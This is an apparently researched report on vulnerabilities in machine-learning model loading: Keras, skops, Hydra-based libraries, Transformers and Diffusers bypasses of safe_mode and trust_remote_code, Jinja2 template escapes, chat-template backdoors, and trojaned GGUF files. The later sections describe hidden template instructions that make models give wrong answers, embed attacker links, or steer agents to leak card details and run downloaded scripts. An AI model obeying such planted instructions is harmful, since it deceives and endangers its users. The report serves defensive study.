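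Keras's developers added `safe_mode` in version 2.13 to refuse Lambda layers that contain Python bytecode, the compiled form of a function. According to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), the check looked only for entries with the class name `__lambda__`, which marks embedded code, and stopped loading if it found one. It allowed entries that named an existing function.

CVE-2025-1550 arose from this gap. Before version 3.9, Keras would import a function from any module the configuration named, and Digregorio and colleagues used this to make it accept a command-running function as a layer. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) describes another way to exploit the weakness, through a Lambda layer that names its function instead of containing it. Keras calls that function while it assembles the model, so the attack works even if the model never makes a prediction.

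Keras always passes a tensor as the function's first argument, so a function that takes a command there would fail. JFrog's researchers got around this by going through a sorting helper in Python's standard library that accepts the tensor and applies a function of the caller's choice to each item in a list.

Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, accepted functions only from Keras and three related packages. A model file could no longer call `os.system`, but it could still call Keras functions that no model needs. Eight days later, JFrog showed that a model file could call `get_file`, Keras's download function, and choose both the web address and the destination folder (CVE-2025-8747). An attacker could use this to place their own key in the folder that controls remote logins to the victim's computer.

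Digregorio and colleagues used Keras's own functions to disable safe mode. One of them, `enable_unsafe_deserialization`, switches the protection off. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-9906*, a `config.json` could call this function during loading, and a Lambda layer in the same file could then run its embedded code, even though the user had set `safe_mode=True`.

Version 3.11.0 fixed both flaws. GCVE's *GHSA-36fq-jgmw-4r9c* (2025) reports that Keras now enforces safe mode before reading any configuration from the file, and that a file can no longer switch it off. The developers also required imported objects to be of a type Keras is meant to save, and put several internal functions on a denylist.

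CVE-2025-9905 was easy to exploit. Keras still opens models in its older HDF5 format, which can also hold Lambda layers with embedded code, but it never passed `safe_mode` to the code that reads them. A user who wrote `safe_mode=True` got no protection and no warning. Keras's documentation said that the setting applied only to the newer format. But OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) says that the person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to silently ignore the setting.

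Google's open-source security team, which coordinates reports about Keras, closed this report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told Digregorio and colleagues that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary because the setting was not reliable enough. In an exchange about one of the Keras reports, it wrote that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". It added that Keras's developers might disagree, and apparently they did, since version 3.11.3 extended safe mode to the older files.

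Google's judgement is convincing for a loader that has to rebuild nearly any object a developer might put in a model. Each Keras fix blocked some functions, and the next attack used others that were still allowed.

Later flaws fit the same pattern. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025) records that the `TorchModuleWrapper` class could run code despite safe mode in Keras versions from 3.11.0 until 3.11.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer in version 3.13.0 that loaded an attacker's TensorFlow SavedModel, which is a program, even with safe mode on. Both components load a model from another framework, so Keras's protection depended on what that framework's format allows.

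Two flaws published in July 2026 affect programs that rebuild individual layers outside Keras's safe-mode context. OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) explains that the guard for Lambda layers treated an unset safe-mode setting as if the user had turned it off. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists all 3.x versions before 3.15.0 as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) describes a similar gap in version 3.15.0, where the method that rebuilds a `TorchModuleWrapper` loads an unrestricted pickle unless the surrounding program has turned safe mode on. Opening a whole model with Keras's ordinary loading function seems to carry less risk from these two flaws.

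Fixes also reach users slowly. Digregorio and colleagues found that, after Keras 3.9.0 came out, some 2.x releases from 2023 were still downloaded far more than most 3.x releases. Many users therefore had none of these fixes, although respondents to the team's survey felt much safer loading a Keras model when they saw `safe_mode=True`.

### skops and the names a user approves

A skops file is a ZIP archive with a JSON description of a scikit-learn model's parts. Before loading the model, skops lists the types in the file that it does not already trust. The user reviews the list, and skops then loads only what the user has approved. This works only if the names on the list match the objects that the loader uses. Digregorio and colleagues found two cases where they did not.

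CVE-2025-54412 affected entries that call a function from Python's `operator` module. Such an entry had one field for the module and one for the function. skops checked the two together, but then ignored the module and looked the function up in `operator`. A harmless case shows the mismatch:

| | Module | Function |
|---|---|---|
| What skops checked | `my_statistics` | `add` |
| What skops called | `operator` | `add` |

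Adding two numbers does no damage, but `operator` also contains a function that calls any other function passed to it.

CVE-2025-54413 affected entries for an object's methods. In these entries, skops did not check the additional field for the method's name, so an attacker could start from a trusted object and step from one attribute to the next until they reached Python's built-in functions. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws. For methods, skops now shows the user the complete name and confirms that the stated class matches the real object.

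CVE-2025-54886 was a vulnerability in the tool that writes a model's description page. If the model file was not a ZIP archive, the tool silently opened it with joblib, which uses pickle. The tool ignored the file's extension, so code in a pickle named `model.skops` would run. Since version 0.13.0, the tool uses joblib only if the user explicitly allows it.

Hugging Face's scanners did not compensate for these gaps. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded demonstrations of the flaws to the hub several weeks after the CVEs became public. None of the scanners supported skops files, and the hub labelled the demonstrations of CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413 "Safe".

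### Settings stored next to safetensors weights

Unit 42's findings about three research libraries are harder for supporters of data-only weights to dismiss than the Keras and skops examples, because two of the libraries work only with safetensors. Keras and skops files describe whole models, so supporters can object that these are not the kind of file they recommend.

All three libraries used Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra's `instantiate` function takes the name of the thing to create, called `_target_`, and its arguments. The libraries' developers used it to create instances of their own classes from settings stored with the model. But `instantiate` accepts the name of any callable, so given `builtins.len` and the text `abc`, it would return 3.

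| Library | Developer and purpose | Where an attacker could put the settings | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | Nvidia, for building many kinds of model | A YAML file in the same archive as the weights | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce, for forecasting | `config.json`, next to the safetensors file | July 2025 |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, for processing images | `config.json`, or the metadata inside the safetensors file | June 2025 |

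FlexTok's flaw shows that a data-only format doesn't protect against unsafe use of the data by the code that loads it. Safetensors allows only text in its `__metadata__` entry, so FlexTok's developers stored lists there as Python text. They converted the text back into values with a standard Python function that doesn't run it. But FlexTok then passed those values to `instantiate`, which could call anything named in them. A malicious file could therefore take over the computer of anyone who loaded it with FlexTok, even though the safetensors format worked as designed.

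Nvidia changed NeMo to compare each target with a list of permitted package names. That check alone is not enough, because a name can begin with a permitted package and lead to code outside it. For example, `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system` leads to the function that runs shell commands. NeMo therefore also imports the target and checks which class or module the resulting object belongs to. Hydra's developers added a denylist that compares only the written names. Unit 42 found it trivial to evade, and Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on it alone.

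As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used these flaws, but attackers had considerable opportunity to create them. The NeMo flaw seems to have existed since at least 2020, and over 700 models on Hugging Face use NeMo's format. Unit 42 also found that models on the hub use more than a hundred Python libraries, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Using Hydra doesn't by itself make a library vulnerable, so a reviewer would have to check how each library calls it.

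According to Unit 42, Hugging Face's core libraries use a safer design. They read only simple values, such as numbers and text, from `config.json` and pass them to a hard-coded set of classes. The case for data-only weights depends on this design. Unit 42's account describes the libraries as of January 2026, but Transformers, the most widely used of them, already had a flaw then that let text in `config.json` run code.

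### What `trust_remote_code` promises

If a repository supplies its own architecture code, an `auto_map` entry in `config.json` specifies which Python file and class Transformers needs. That file can do anything a malicious pickle can, so Transformers won't run it unless the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which generates images, video and audio, has the same setting. Its error message includes the file's name, a link to it and a suggestion to inspect it.

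A user who leaves the setting off can reasonably expect that loading a model will run no code from its publisher, while turning it on means accepting whatever Python the repository contains. The setting has no effect on files that the user runs by hand. Pluto Security cites the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which the security company HiddenLayer exposed in 2026. It contained a program that stole passwords and keys, which victims had to start themselves. Hugging Face counted about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the count doesn't show how many people ran the program.

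### CVE-2026-4372: code from a field in `config.json`

The flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, got past the setting without any Python file in the model's repository. Pluto Security describes the following chain:

1. Transformers copied every field it did not recognise from `config.json` onto its configuration object. This included fields whose names start with an underscore, which Python programmers use for internal values.
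2. One internal field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code that computes attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other.
3. If the field's value had the form `owner/name`, Transformers treated it as a hub repository of kernels, which are fast routines for graphics processors. It used a separate package, also called `kernels`, to download that repository.
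4. Python imported the download, and importing a Python package runs its code.

Nothing in this chain checked `trust_remote_code`. The model then loaded normally, and the user saw no warning.

Hugging Face's developers had foreseen part of the danger. Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration, and it replaced the public field `attn_implementation` with the user's own choice when it loaded one. But it did not remove or replace the internal field during loading, which is when an attacker could use it.

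Sources differ on which versions this affected. Pluto Security gives 4.56.0 to 5.2.x and identifies the August 2025 code change that introduced the vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto's range is more likely to be right because it is based on the code's history, but upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes the problem in either case.

The attack also needed the optional `kernels` package. Underhill (2026) notes in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* that this package is common on systems that run models on GPUs. Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions during the 27 weeks of exposure, and about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. Even if every copy of `kernels` had been installed alongside a vulnerable version of Transformers, that would be less than 1% of the Transformers downloads.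 Downloads are a rough guide to the number of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but the gap is so large that the 232 million figure greatly overstates the danger. Pluto argues that the need for `kernels` concentrated the risk on valuable GPU systems instead of reducing it, but it probably did both.

Transformers 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, no longer copies `_attn_implementation_internal` or a similar field from a file. It also refuses kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection unless the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as requiring explicit consent. The consent rule is the stronger protection because it applies however the name of a kernel repository reaches the loader. The ban on particular fields is a denylist, and Pluto warns that it works only if the developers anticipate every dangerous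 field, now and in future versions.

Hugging Face released the fix ten days after Pluto reported the flaw, but the CVE appeared only on 24 May, 81 days after the release. Until then, the only public notice was a brief mention in the release notes, which omitted the flaw's severity and the fact that it allowed code execution. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads.

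### Diffusers and the file called `None.py`

Diffusers builds a pipeline, which combines several models with the code that runs them together. Its loading function first calls `download`, which fetches the repository and checks it for custom code. The loader then reads the downloaded files and imports any custom code it finds. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) found that only `download` enforced the `trust_remote_code` setting. To bypass it, an attacker had to supply code that `download` would miss and the loader would find.

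CVE-2026-44827 did this with a file name. If the user doesn't ask for a custom pipeline, Diffusers stores `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The loader then inserted that value into a file name, much as this harmless program does:

```
custom_pipeline = None
print(f"{custom_pipeline}.py")
```

The program prints `None.py`. The loader looked for a file with that name in the repository and imported it if it existed. The check in `download` first tested whether anyone had asked for a custom pipeline, so it never looked for `None.py`. The attacker could leave the configuration unchanged and have `None.py` supply a working pipeline, so the file itself would be the only visible sign of the attack.

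CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. `download` fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and each request took the newest version at that moment. If the publisher added custom code between the two requests, the user received unchecked code. In Zaban and Shani's test, this gap lasted about 0.3 seconds.

An attacker can't time a switch to hit one particular victim's 0.3-second gap, but a popular model offers many chances. Suppose 10,000 people download a model for the first time each day, spread evenly over the day. The average number of people in the gap at any moment is then 10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400, or about 0.035, so an attacker would have to switch the files about 29 times on average to catch one victim. Anyone who began a download while the malicious version was in place would see the usual refusal, so the attack might attract attention. Pinning a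 full commit hash should close the gap, but it would not help if the pinned version already contained `None.py`.

Zaban and Shani also describe three variants that another researcher reported, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another, and `download` checked the file list of the wrong repository. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so Diffusers never called `download`. Two of the three require the user to name the attacker's repository as the pipeline's source. The third needs only a local folder containing a custom component, which makes it more dangerous to someone who copies a stranger's model.

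Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all these flaws by moving the check to the point where the library imports the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine to 1 May. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers advise users who can't upgrade to inspect a local folder for unexpected Python files before loading it.

Zaban and Shani reported a related flaw in Transformers that affects people who turn on `trust_remote_code` after reading the code. Some of the library's loading functions record the commit of the configuration but do not use it when they fetch the Python file. A publisher could therefore replace the reviewed code during the download. Transformers prints a warning that it has fetched a new version, but runs the new code anyway. Users can avoid this by pinning the revision of the code, as the warning suggests.

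### Checks that sat apart from the code they guarded

OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* gives the more exact account of what the Diffusers flaws have in common. The developers had put the check in `download` instead of where Diffusers loads the module, so any route that avoided `download` also avoided the check. Zaban and Shani attribute every flaw to a gap in time between checking the files and using them. That describes the 0.3-second race well but not `None.py`, which would have worked in a repository that never changed.

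Several of the other failures have the same structure. Pluto Security compares its finding with CVE-2025-32434, the flaw that let TorchScript archives bypass PyTorch's `weights_only` setting.

| Software | Where the check was | What acted without it |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `weights_only` | The restricted pickle loader | The TorchScript loader |
| Keras, `safe_mode` | The loader for .keras files | The loader for older HDF5 files |
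| skops | The names compared with the approved list | The loader, which used other fields |
| Transformers, `trust_remote_code` | The code that loads custom architectures | The kernel loader |
| Diffusers, `trust_remote_code` | The `download` function | The code that imports custom pipelines |

vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, shows how easily such a gap returns. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* describes a configuration class that fetched and ran Python from a second repository even with `trust_remote_code` off. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes a broader version of the problem, in which vLLM loaded `auto_map` code during startup without consulting the setting. The developers fixed both. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* then reported two model files in which they had written `trust_remote_code=True` as a fixed value, which overrode the user's choice. Neither earlier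 fix covered those files.

If developers put the check inside the one function that imports outside code, as Diffusers now does, every route has to pass it. Some failures had other causes. NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok had no check, and Keras 3.9 checked names at the point of import but permitted too many of them. Developers therefore also have to get the list of permitted names right.

These attacks show that a repository can be unsafe even when its weights file contains only data. The Hydra and Keras attacks worked because the loaders imported objects named in the configuration file, and the Transformers attack worked because the library fetched a package named in the file. A loader doesn't have to do either, so the attacks are weaker evidence that every configuration file is code.

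### A test that could settle the dispute

Such a loader would read data-only weights and accept only listed configuration fields with simple values. It would look up the architecture's name in a table that comes with the library and stop with an error if the name was missing. It would never download code or import anything named in the file, and no setting would override this.

Some programs already come close. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, saves them as JSON. The library supplies the structure that all its models share, so the file doesn't have to name any Python objects. ONNX and llama.cpp are similarly restricted. llama.cpp's GGUF parser has had memory bugs and ONNX has had file-reading flaws, but none of these involved a configuration that named a Python function.

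These examples are an incomplete test, because XGBoost covers one family of models and llama.cpp is not a Python library. Transformers would be a better test because it supports many architectures and researchers examine it closely. With `trust_remote_code` off, it is already close to the strict design, but version 5.3.0 still copies any configuration field that isn't on its denylist. If Hugging Face replaced the denylist with an allowlist, several years of vulnerability reports would show whether configurations could still run code. If the only remaining flaws were parser bugs, supporters of data-only weights would be right about the models the loader accepts.

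The share of models that the loader refuses also matters. Flair's developers switched off PyTorch's pickle allowlist because it refused their models. Counting the popular repositories that need remote code would show whether users of a strict loader have the same reason to turn it off. Unit 42 observes that the latest advances often require new code as well as new weights, so most of the refused models would be among the newest. Even XGBoost's developers recommend pickle for preserving training settings that the JSON file leaves out.

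## Can a model file do harm without running code when it loads?

The chat template is a program from the publisher that the user's machine would still run even if a strict loader never imported anything named in a file. Most of the defences described so far deal with attackers' code that runs while a file loads, so they do little about a program that runs afterwards.

### How a template builds the prompt

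A language model reads one continuous text, but a chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant). System messages hold standing instructions from whoever set up the program, and models are trained to prioritize them. Before every reply, the runtime (the program that runs the model) passes the list to the template, which joins the messages and puts markers around each one so the model can tell the roles apart.

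Developers write most templates in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. Templates need these for legitimate tasks such as formatting tool calls, but they also let a template react to what the user writes. The following Python does the work of a small template with one harmless addition:

```
prompt = ""
if "recipe" in messages[-1]["content"]:
    prompt += "Give all quantities in grams.\n"
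for message in messages:
    prompt += start_marker[message["role"]]
    prompt += message["content"] + end_marker
```

If the latest message contains the word "recipe", the model receives an extra instruction. The chat window doesn't show the instruction, so the user gets a recipe in grams without knowing why.

A hostile template can attack the engine that executes it, or it can leave the engine alone and mislead the model.

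### Escaping from the template engine

Jinja2 is a Python library whose expressions can read the attributes of Python objects. In an ordinary Jinja2 environment, a template can use these attributes to get from a string to its class and eventually to functions that start other programs. Jinja2 also offers a sandboxed environment that blocks access to the attributes needed to do this.

Until May 2024, llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates in the ordinary environment. According to GitLab, the package read the template from the GGUF file's metadata when loading the model and executed the template when building a prompt. A stranger's GGUF file could therefore run Python code even though its weights were only data. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates its severity 9.6 out of 10.

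Other developers later made the same mistake. The Hacker News (2026) reports that vLLM's developers fixed a similar flaw in late 2025. In April 2026, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC, 2026) disclosed CVE-2026-5760 in SGLang, another program for serving language models. SGLang's function for sorting documents by relevance executed the model's template without a sandbox. The attack started only when a request reached that function, not when the hostile model was loaded.

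CERT/CC recommended switching to Jinja2's sandboxed environment, having received no reply or patch from SGLang's developers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so a fix seems to have been released later. Ordinary templates still work in the sandbox, so these escapes are bugs that developers can fix, like memory bugs in a parser.

### Instructions the user never sees

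Chat templates are meant to add text to the prompt, so a sandboxed template engine still lets them do it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured what an attacker can achieve just by adding text. They altered the templates of eighteen models from seven families and left the weights unchanged. If the user's latest message contained a certain phrase, the altered template put a hidden system instruction at the start of the prompt.

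The researchers tested each model with the original and the altered template, and with and without the phrase, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the phrase or the template alone. In one experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of the four conditions. With both the altered template and the phrase, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. With only one of them, it stayed within about two percentage points of 89.6% on average. One model named Sydney as the capital of Australia, in the same confident tone as its correct answers.

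Larger models obeyed the hidden instruction more often in every family that the researchers tested at clearly different sizes.

| Family | Smallest model | Accuracy under attack | Largest model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion parameters | 19.2% | 70 billion | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 17.2% | 72 billion | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 67.6% | 8 billion | 29.6% |
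| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 11.0% | 27 billion | 4.6% |

Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions well are easier to misuse in this way, but they acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

In another experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's web address in its answer. On average, the models did so about 90% of the time when told to make the address visible, 81% when told to hide it in an HTML comment, and two-thirds of the time when told to encode it. Without the attack, no model produced the address.

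The researchers ran only three of the eighteen models on all four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). The results differed little between engines, which is unsurprising because each engine gives the model the same text.

The damage can be greater if the model controls an agent, a program that uses tools such as a browser or a command shell. In four test purchases, a browsing agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the order as usual. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B.

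The paper slightly overstates its result when it claims that the attack bypassed every defence tested. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%. But with that defence the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks, so nobody would use it.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the template inserts a hidden instruction into the system prompt of a model that sorts texts into categories.

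These attacks have much the same effect as a backdoor in the weights, but the attacker doesn't have to train anything. Adding a few lines to the template is enough, and anyone who opens the template can read them.

### A trojan after the last tensor

The first known attacks of this kind on Hugging Face came to light in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. They belonged to two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, and all five offered "uncensored" models, which are supposed to refuse fewer requests.

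Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Mir2k had added a Windows trojan after the last tensor in each file. Runtimes such as llama.cpp never read that part of a GGUF file, so the trojan didn't affect how the model loaded or what it output. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for.

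To start the trojan, the template added a system message that made the model begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command shell. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and launched it. According to Düzgün's analysis, the trojan could then steal saved passwords and record keystrokes and the webcam.

Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who inspected a template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded the files before the change have the trojan on their disks, but their models don't output requests to start it.

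The three timdedid models contained no trojan. If the user's latest message included the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling coding agents to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. The models have 1.7 billion parameters, and results for small models varied widely in the tests by Fogel and colleagues. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters included the visible web address 39% of the time, and a Gemma model with 2 billion did so every time, so it is hard to say how often the timdedid attack would have succeeded. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

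### How well the findings hold up

One researcher did the scan and counted downloads as victims in the title, but acknowledged in the text that the number of downloads is not the number of people. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked some of the findings on 29 November. Hugging Face's public API listed all five repositories as disabled, but Ollama's library still had a copy of one timdedid model, with the same hash as the malicious file in Düzgün's report. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy, after 2,807 downloads.

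Hugging Face does not seem to have published its own analysis. Its takedown of the repositories shows that it objected to them, but the account of what the trojan does still depends on Düzgün.

According to Faisal, the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. Casey and colleagues classed about one in 930 of the model files they loaded as malicious. Malicious templates therefore appear to be much rarer than malicious pickles, but the two studies counted different things, and a scan can miss a template whose instructions are disguised.

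Attackers also persuade people to paste commands without using a model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in the same month that used at least 3,501 demo pages on Hugging Face. The pages led visitors to a site with instructions to run a command that installed a password stealer. A poisoned model gives attackers an advantage because its users already trust it enough to ask it questions.

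### Rejecting or removing unused bytes

A GGUF loader could reject files like Mir2k's by comparing the end of the last tensor with the length of the file. In the small GGUF example with the tensor `w`, the weights start at byte 128 and take up 16 bytes, so anything after the first 144 bytes is unused. The loader would have to allow a few trailing zeros, since some programs pad the last tensor. Harmless files don't need more than that, so this rule should cause users little trouble. The safetensors loader already requires tensors to fill the file exactly.

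Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can instead rebuild the file, keeping the weights unchanged and removing hidden data, including bytes after the last tensor. Users have to verify any signature before rebuilding, because it won't match the new file. The tool was two days old at the time. Cornelißen had not tested it and advised users to read its code and preferably run it in isolation.

Neither measure removes a program hidden in the weights. Düzgün cites 2021 work in which researchers stored malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights, and a rebuilt file would preserve it. An attacker doesn't need to hide a program in the file, because a template can contain instructions for an agent to download one, as timdedid's did. Checking the template therefore matters more than removing unused bytes, though removing them does take away a convenient hiding place.

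### Comparing and replacing templates

Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and shows every line that differs. A user can use it to compare a stranger's quantised copy with a file from a source they trust. The tool would show the addition, but it would also show legitimate changes, such as a company's own system prompt, so someone would have to review the differences.

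The comparison must use the downloaded file. Pillar Security, where two of the researchers work, warned in July 2025 that an attacker can make a repository's page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. Hugging Face had told the researchers in June that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability.

The researchers also propose that hubs scan for templates that loop over the messages, check the user's text for a particular phrase and add a system instruction. Mir2k's template apparently added its instruction to every conversation without checking for a phrase, so a scanner that required all three signs would probably miss it. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could disguise the pattern.

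Human review of templates may be practical because most repositories reuse the same ones. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. Reading them all would take about 520 hours at ten minutes each. An attacker could increase the reviewing time by uploading thousands of slightly different templates, but a hub could then label the templates it had not yet reviewed.

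A user can also avoid the publisher's template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends the `--chat-template-file` option, which makes the runtime use a template the user has reviewed instead of the one in the file. For a copy of a well-known model, the original developer's template is an obvious choice.

### Which defences would have helped

| Defence | Mir2k: the user runs a command | timdedid: an agent runs a script |
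|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Helps only if the user runs the command inside it | Limits the damage if the agent's tools run inside it |
| Restricted pickle loader | No effect | No effect |
| Scanner | Can find the template and the trojan if it checks for both | Can find the template |
| Data-only format | Safetensors would exclude the appended trojan but not the template | No effect on the template |
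| Memory-safe parser | No effect | No effect |
| Verification of the publisher | Helps if the user accepts only publishers they trust | Helps if the user accepts only publishers they trust |

The evidence is strongest against the view that a data-only format is enough to make a model safe. Reading safetensors weights still runs no code, as intended, but a repository with safetensors weights can carry the same kind of template in a separate file. Whether loading runs code is therefore the right test for choosing a loader, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to use, especially with an agent that can run commands.

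Sandboxing a model does not protect against commands that are run outside the sandbox. If a user runs llama.cpp in a virtual machine but pastes a malicious command from the model into PowerShell on the host, the command runs on the host. An agent needs its own isolation because its tools may run outside the sandbox that contains the model.

Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. Cornelißen adds that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. A scanner that reads templates and checks for unused bytes could close much of this gap in coverage.

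The two attacks don't change the case for restricted loaders and memory-safe parsers, since neither used a pickle or a memory bug. They somewhat strengthen the case for verification, because a signature can cover the template too, but Mir2k could have signed every version. Pinning the first commit would have kept the clean template, but the file already contained the trojan.

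## Who should stop a malicious file: the hub, the library or the user?

Hugging Face hosted Mir2k's poisoned models, a runtime such as llama.cpp loaded them, and users chose to download them. A check at any of these points might have stopped the attack, but defenders disagree about who should be responsible for checking.

The argument for stopping malicious files at the hub is that it receives every upload before any user does, and removing one file protects everyone who has not yet downloaded it. Several security companies have focused on the hub. Cisco, for example, provides malware scanning of every public file on Hugging Face with an updated version of ClamAV. These companies have a commercial interest in hub-based security, but the argument for it does not depend on that interest.

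Others think the library should stop malicious files, because it handles every load, including files that come by email or from a colleague rather than from a hub, and because most users keep its default settings. Digregorio and colleagues want developers to keep insecure legacy formats disabled until the user has turned them on and seen a clear warning.

The developers of TensorFlow, PyTorch and llama.cpp leave most of the work of stopping malicious files to users and tell them to isolate untrusted models. Only the user knows how much they trust a publisher and what an attacker would find on their machine.

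Hugging Face assigns some responsibility to the hub, the library and the user. It scans uploads, but it tells users in its documentation on pickle scanning that checking a file is their responsibility. When it announced a partnership with the cloud security company Wiz, it also asked the AI community to press library developers for secure defaults. It complained that open-source projects and large technology and security firms had been "largely silent", leaving Hugging Face to pay for most of the protection itself.

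### What the hubs check

In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues compared the public documentation of five hubs. Only Hugging Face documented any scanning.

| Hub | Where the models are stored | Documented scanning | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own Git repositories | Malware, pickle and secret scans, and two outside scanners | Warning labels |
| Kaggle Models | Kaggle's servers | None | Isolated notebooks and standard formats |
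| TensorFlow Hub | Kaggle, since 2023 | None | None; its standard format, SavedModel, can hold a hostile program |
| Keras Hub | A central collection | None | The .keras format and Keras's own checks |
| PyTorch Hub | Publishers' GitHub repositories | None | A list of submitted models, which users can ignore |

PyTorch Hub's loading function, `torch.hub.load`, downloads a GitHub repository and runs the Python script that builds the model. The hub stores no models itself. PyTorch's developers maintain a list of models that publishers have submitted, but the function accepts any public repository. Using it with a stranger's repository carries much the same risk as turning on `trust_remote_code`.

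A hub may scan files without documenting it, and the other four may have changed their practice since 2025. Hugging Face has added to its checks. In October 2025, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results now appear on Hugging Face's file pages.

Hugging Face's secret scan searches every new or changed file for passwords, access tokens and keys, and Hugging Face emails the user if it finds one that works. Unlike the malware and pickle scans, this mainly protects publishers. It also helps downloaders, because an attacker with a publisher's token could replace a trusted model.

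### Warning users or blocking the file

A hub that finds a suspicious file can warn users about it or refuse to distribute it. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a system of warnings. The hub scans each file at every commit and marks it "ok" or "infected". If it rates any file unsafe, it warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove the file. Users can learn little from a missing badge, because the file may still be waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or the scan may have failed.

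According to *4M Models Scanned*, Protect AI offers automatic blocking to customers of its product Guardian, but ordinary visitors to Hugging Face see only Protect AI's scan results. Hugging Face itself disables some repositories, as it did with Mir2k's.

Hugging Face considered banning pickle or doing nothing about it, but chose a middle ground "for now". It scans files, shows warnings and offers safetensors as an alternative. It argues that many people use pickle for tests or other low-risk work and that the community should be able to choose its tools. It has not ruled out ending support for the format.

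The labels that Qin and colleagues collected in their survey of popular new repositories give an idea of what stricter blocking would cost.

| Hugging Face's label | Files | Share | Publisher of the most popular model | Its monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% | OpenAI | 7.2 million |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% | Nvidia | 1.5 million |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% | boltzgen | 0.6 million |

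The 21 "unsafe" files were all harmless, so blocking them would have stopped no attacks and would have cut off access to a model with about 600,000 monthly downloads. Blocking the "caution" files as well would have removed about a third of the collection. The sample covers only popular models, so it probably makes blocking look worse than a sample of the whole hub would.

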